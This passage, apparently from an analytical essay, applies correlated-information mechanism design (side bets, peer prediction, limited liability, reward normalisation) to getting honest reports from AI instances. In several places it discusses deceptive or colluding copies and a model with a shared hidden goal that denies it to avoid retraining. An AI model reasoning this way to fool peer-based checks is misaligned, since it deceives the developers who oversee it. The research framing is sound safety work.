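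The theories differ less in practice than this suggests. A causal reasoner that notices it is inclined to lie can treat that as evidence about B before it chooses, and it will lie if it concludes that B is probably inclined to lie too. An evidential reasoner has no reason to lie if lying together would gain it nothing. The designer can avoid the dispute by choosing a mechanism under which copies lose whether they lie together or alone. Correlated Agreement does this for constant reports, but it can't for a hidden goal that all copies share, because their matching denials don't show that the goal is absent.

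### Groups with several liars

In the method of Qiu and colleagues, honesty scores at least as high as any other equilibrium, provided the expert's predictions fit what the participants really do. If A and B always reported "heavy", such an expert would learn to predict "heavy" with certainty, and their scores would fall to zero. But if the expert kept expecting honest reports, this collusion would give each of them 0.29, about five times the honest average of 0.06.

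To test what happens when more than one participant lies, Qiu and colleagues instructed one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half the group. In that case, training on the scores would have reinforced deception.

A much weaker expert, with 360 million parameters, was more resistant to deception. It gave honest copies higher scores when one or two of the four copies were deceptive, but results varied by subject when three were. The researchers also compared each copy's score with what it would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. Overall, honesty scored higher in all three groups, even for a copy surrounded by three liars. With this expert, a copy trained on its own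 score would have had some incentive to become honest even in a mostly deceptive group. The two experts differ in developer as well as size, so the comparison doesn't establish that a smaller expert is safer.

Another test makes it less likely that the method simply rewards whatever most participants say. The researchers ran an honest and a deceptive version of each of three models from different families, so neither side had a majority. Weak experts still tended to do better when the participants were much stronger than the experts.

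None of these tests involved full collusion, because each deceptive copy followed an instruction to mislead and had no reason to make its lies match the others'. The training experiment didn't test collusion either. The researchers scored all the answers before training began, so the model never faced peers that had changed along with it, and its lies couldn't earn higher scores as they spread. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and they leave collusion to further research. They suggest aiming for guarantees like those of computer systems that keep working when some of their parts send false messages. A direct test would train several copies together on each other's scores and check a sample of their answers during training to see whether high scores still go with true answers.

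## Whether rewards to an AI can be large enough

The usual remedy for a weak correlation or an uncertain belief has been to multiply a reward, by 12 in one case, 288 in another and 5,000 in a third. Bergemann and colleagues can do this because they set no limit on an AI agent's reward, and a developer can raise it without spending money. Economists had found long before that side bets need this freedom. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, recounts that Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that a seller can't take the full surplus if the bidders have limited liability (a cap on their losses) or dislike risk.

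### When an agent can lose only so much

In the matching example, where each of two agents can gain g by misreporting either signal, the prize and the fine must add up to g/(2q − 1). A bet that is fair to an honest agent needs a fine of qg/(2q − 1), or 3g at q = 0.6 and 25.5g at q = 0.51. If an agent can lose only L, and L is less than this, the designer has to put the rest into the prize. An honest agent then expects

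q[g/(2q − 1) − L] − (1 − q)L = qg/(2q − 1) − L.

The agent's surplus is therefore the part of the fine that the designer couldn't impose. With no fines, the designer can still get truthful reports, but the prize must be 5g at q = 0.6 and 50g at q = 0.51. An honest agent then keeps 3g or 25.5g on average, where g is what it would gain by lying.

A cap does less damage in the repair example, where only light types want to lie. If A can lose at most 4 on the bet, the company can halve the original stakes, to a prize of 2 and a fine of 4. The bet is still fair to a heavy type, but it costs a liar 2 on average. A light type would gain 4 by lying, so the company has to leave it the other 2. The company then keeps 7 on average, compared with 8 under the full bet and 6 with no bet. If a repair is worth only 9, the company does better by ordering heavy repairs half the time. This halves the gain from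 lying to 2, which the smaller bet cancels, and the company keeps 4.25 on average instead of 4.

*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) finds a similar trade-off for an agent whose costs are correlated with a public signal. If the cap is loose enough for payments to deter the agent from imitating types with nearly the same costs, but too tight for them to deter every lie, the best contract changes how much the agent produces and leaves it no rent.

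The effect of a cap also depends on what it applies to. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) compares an agent that can never owe money with one that can never end up worse off. In the repair example, A receives 6 for a heavy repair plus the result of the bet, so it ends up with 10 or owes 2. The company can avoid charging A by basing the bet on B's and C's reports together. Under the three-instance prior used earlier, B and C both have heavy modules with probability 1/2 if A's is heavy and 1/6 if A's is light. The company can pay A 12 for a heavy report if B and C also both report "heavy", and nothing otherwise. A heavy type then expects 6 and a lying light type expects 2, which in each case just covers the cost of the repair.

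But half the time, A then does a heavy repair and receives nothing for it. If A must never end up worse off, no fair bet is possible, and a light type keeps its full 4. Demougin and Garvie likewise find that, in their setting, a ban on negative payments does no harm if the signal responds strongly enough to the agent's type, but a ban on losses always does harm.

### When an agent dislikes risk

Even without a cap, a risk-averse agent wants compensation for taking a fair bet. For small risks, this compensation is roughly proportional to the variance of the payment. The variance of the fair bet is about 0.14g² at q = 0.9 and 625g² at q = 0.51, about 4,400 times as large. The company has to pay honest agents this compensation, so it can't keep the whole surplus. Danau and Vinella note that limited liability can be seen as an extreme form of risk aversion, in which the agent refuses any chance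 of a loss beyond the cap.

A seller can still leave risk-averse buyers no surplus if their values are strongly correlated. *An optimal auction with correlated values and risk aversion* (2005) studies buyers with two possible values and a constant degree of risk aversion. If the correlation between their values is above 1/3, the seller's best auction leaves them no surplus, however risk-averse they are. When the two values are equally likely, the correlation is 2q − 1, as Arya and colleagues note, where q is the probability that the buyers' values match, so q must be above 2/3. The seller may still have to compensate the buyers for the risk they bear. A sufficiently risk-averse seller wouldn't use such an auction, even with risk-neutral buyers.

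Crémer told Amarante that large payments were "not good enough" as an explanation for why nobody uses Crémer-McLean auctions, because sellers also use ordinary auctions where bidders' values are quite highly correlated. Amarante suggests another reason, which is that payments in ordinary auctions depend only on the bids, so the seller can't distinguish two bidders who have the same value but different beliefs about the others. This limit matters less for a company with AI instances, because the company can ask them for their beliefs as well as their findings.

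### Rewards in training

Whether any of these limits apply to an AI depends on how it values rewards. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the reward adds to the value the agent already puts on the outcome. An agent that would gain 4 from the outcome by lying but lose 5 in reward will therefore be honest.

A reward in training reinforces behaviour whether or not the model wants the reward. Training also changes what the model values, so the amount the designer subtracts to cancel the model's own preferences may shift during training. A developer can still use the theory to work out which behaviour its rewards will reinforce, but the size of a reward then affects the model only through how the training algorithm uses it.

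The size of the rewards makes no difference to some algorithms. Qiu and colleagues, for example, trained their model on pairs of answers chosen by rank. Multiplying every score by 17 would have given the same pairs and the same model. The multiplier could have mattered only if they had added another reward, such as one for a repair, before ranking.

Other algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit, so that a few extreme cases don't destabilise training. This has the same effect as limited liability. Suppose the algorithm clips losses on the bet at 5, so that the original bet now wins 4 or loses 5. A light type that lies then loses an average of 2 on the bet, which doesn't cancel the gain of 4 from lying. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards the bet can produce, the bet can deter a gain from lying of at most (2q − 1)R.

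Many current algorithms also rescale rewards within a batch by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Multiplying every reward by a thousand therefore has no effect. Multiplying only the bet makes it a larger part of the total, but its random variation grows along with the advantage of honesty, so larger stakes help only up to a limit. The last column of the table gives this limit for a batch in which most reports are honest.

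| Probability of a match, q | Largest gain from lying the bet can deter | Honesty's largest advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8R | 2.7 |
| 2/3 | 0.33R | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.2R | 0.41 |
| 0.51 | 0.02R | 0.04 |

Training can work with a small average advantage, but the number of reports it needs is proportional to the inverse square of that advantage, so it would need about 300 times as many reports at q = 0.51 as at q = 2/3.

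Large stakes also weaken the effect of the rest of the reward. In the repair example with q = 0.51, the prize and the fine have to add up to 200, so the reward's standard deviation is about 100. If the company also gives 1 unit of reward for a tidier repair, dividing rewards by the standard deviation shrinks that unit to about 0.01. The company spends no money on the larger bet, but the model learns less about doing repairs well.

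### Scores and promises

After training, a company can tell an instance that it will receive a score, and the instance may care about that score because of its training. Bergemann and colleagues note that a model's preferences usually depend on its instructions, so the company might be able to use a prompt to make the model care about the score. But points in a prompt have no fixed value relative to effort or other goals. A model may treat a fine of 8,000 points much like a fine of 8. If it cares only about getting a positive score, or has a goal it would never give up for points, increasing the number of points at stake won't help.

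The company could measure the exchange rate on jobs where it already knows the state of the modules. It would vary the fine and see at what level A stops calling light modules heavy. It could also give A some points in advance to test whether the value of a point depends on how many A already has. If a fine of 8 deters A when it has no points but not when it has 1,000, each point is worth less to A as it gains more, and the company has to treat A as risk-averse. The test fails if A recognises it and behaves differently on real jobs.

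A real payment would have to be something the deployed system values, such as computing time or a say in how the company spends some money. Such payments are no longer free, and the system usually owns nothing that the company could take as a fine. The company could first give A a deposit that it can take back, but if A keeps the deposit when it is honest and its report matches, the deposit is effectively a prize.

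Payment also has to be credible, since the theory assumes that the designer commits to the rule in advance and the agents believe it. An instance can do little to check whether it will be paid, because its context may end before the payment is due and the company controls what any later instance sees. The instance may also suspect that the offer is part of a test.

Suppose A is sure that the company will collect its fines but thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will pay the prizes. A prize of 4 is then worth 2 to A, and a heavy type that reports honestly expects to lose (1/3)8 − (2/3)2 = 1.33. The company can restore the original incentives by promising 8, but if it keeps that promise, it pays an average of 2.67, net of fines, on every honest heavy report. If A doesn't believe the promise at all, no prize is large enough. An outside trustee who held the payment could make the promise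 more credible, if A had reason to believe the trustee existed.

### Keeping the stakes small

Defenders of side bets can reply that many applications don't need large stakes. If signals match 90% of the time, the fine is only 1.125g, and copies of one model often agree at least that closely. But when the copies agree because they make the same mistakes, the fine is small but their reports are less informative about the world.

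More peers can also reduce the fine. With one peer, the repair example needs a fine of 8. With two, the scheme that pays 12 or nothing amounts to a bet that wins or loses 6. Adding more peers lowers the fine further, but never below about 5.5. If the modules are related only because the same team wrote them, the reports from very many modules show how careful that team was. A is then in effect betting on the team, and it can infer more from its own module about the team than about any other single module. The saving is greatest when the correlation between pairs is weak. At q = 0.51, the fine falls from 25.5g towards about 4g. It wouldn't fall at all if the other instances' reports were always identical, since a hundred reports would then give no more information than one.

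Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, prove a similar result for customer reviews when fines are impossible. They assume that customers' experiences are independent given the quality of the product. In their example, customers rating a plumber lose 1% of the plumber's price by reporting and can gain up to 6% by lying. The smallest payments that keep them honest average 7% of the price when the website compares each review with one other, 5.5% with two others and 5.2% with three. Payments based on a quadratic scoring rule and one other review would cost 19%. Across 2,000 random examples, the smallest payments were a half to a third as large as those based on standard scoring rules. They add that highly risk-averse customers would need much larger payments.

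Comparing reports also reduces the gain from lying. The website sometimes withholds a review that other reviews make implausible, and is more likely to do so when the reviewer would have gained a lot by lying. In the plumber example, comparing each review with three others in this way cuts the average payment to 2% of the price, while any useful review has at most a 2% chance of being withheld. A company could do something similar by inspecting A's module whenever A reports "heavy" and both B and C report "light".

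When the agents advise on one shared decision, the payments can become very small. *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003) defines an agent as informationally small if its own information hardly changes what the group's combined information implies about the world. Such an agent gains little by distorting the group's conclusion, so a small payment is enough to keep it honest. In *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2006), these payments are never negative, so limited liability isn't a problem. As the number of agents grows, even the total payment approaches zero, because each agent's influence falls much faster than the number of agents rises. In the earlier example of officers advising a commander, the chance that one officer's lie changes the decision, multiplied by the number of officers, falls from 0.07 with 51 officers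 to 0.0013 with 101.

The same reasoning could apply if a company asks a hundred instances whether a program is generally reliable, and each has read a different part of it. It doesn't apply if the program has one security hole and only A has read the module that contains it, because A is then informationally large however many other instances take part.

Adding more peers also doesn't help much if g, the gain from lying, is very large. Copies that share a hidden goal can be certain of each other's types, so the fine needs to be only slightly larger than g. But if admitting to the goal would lead the developer to train it away, g includes everything the model expects to achieve by keeping the goal through later deployments. If g is larger than the whole range of rewards that matter to the model, a bet can't deter the lie even when types are perfectly correlated.
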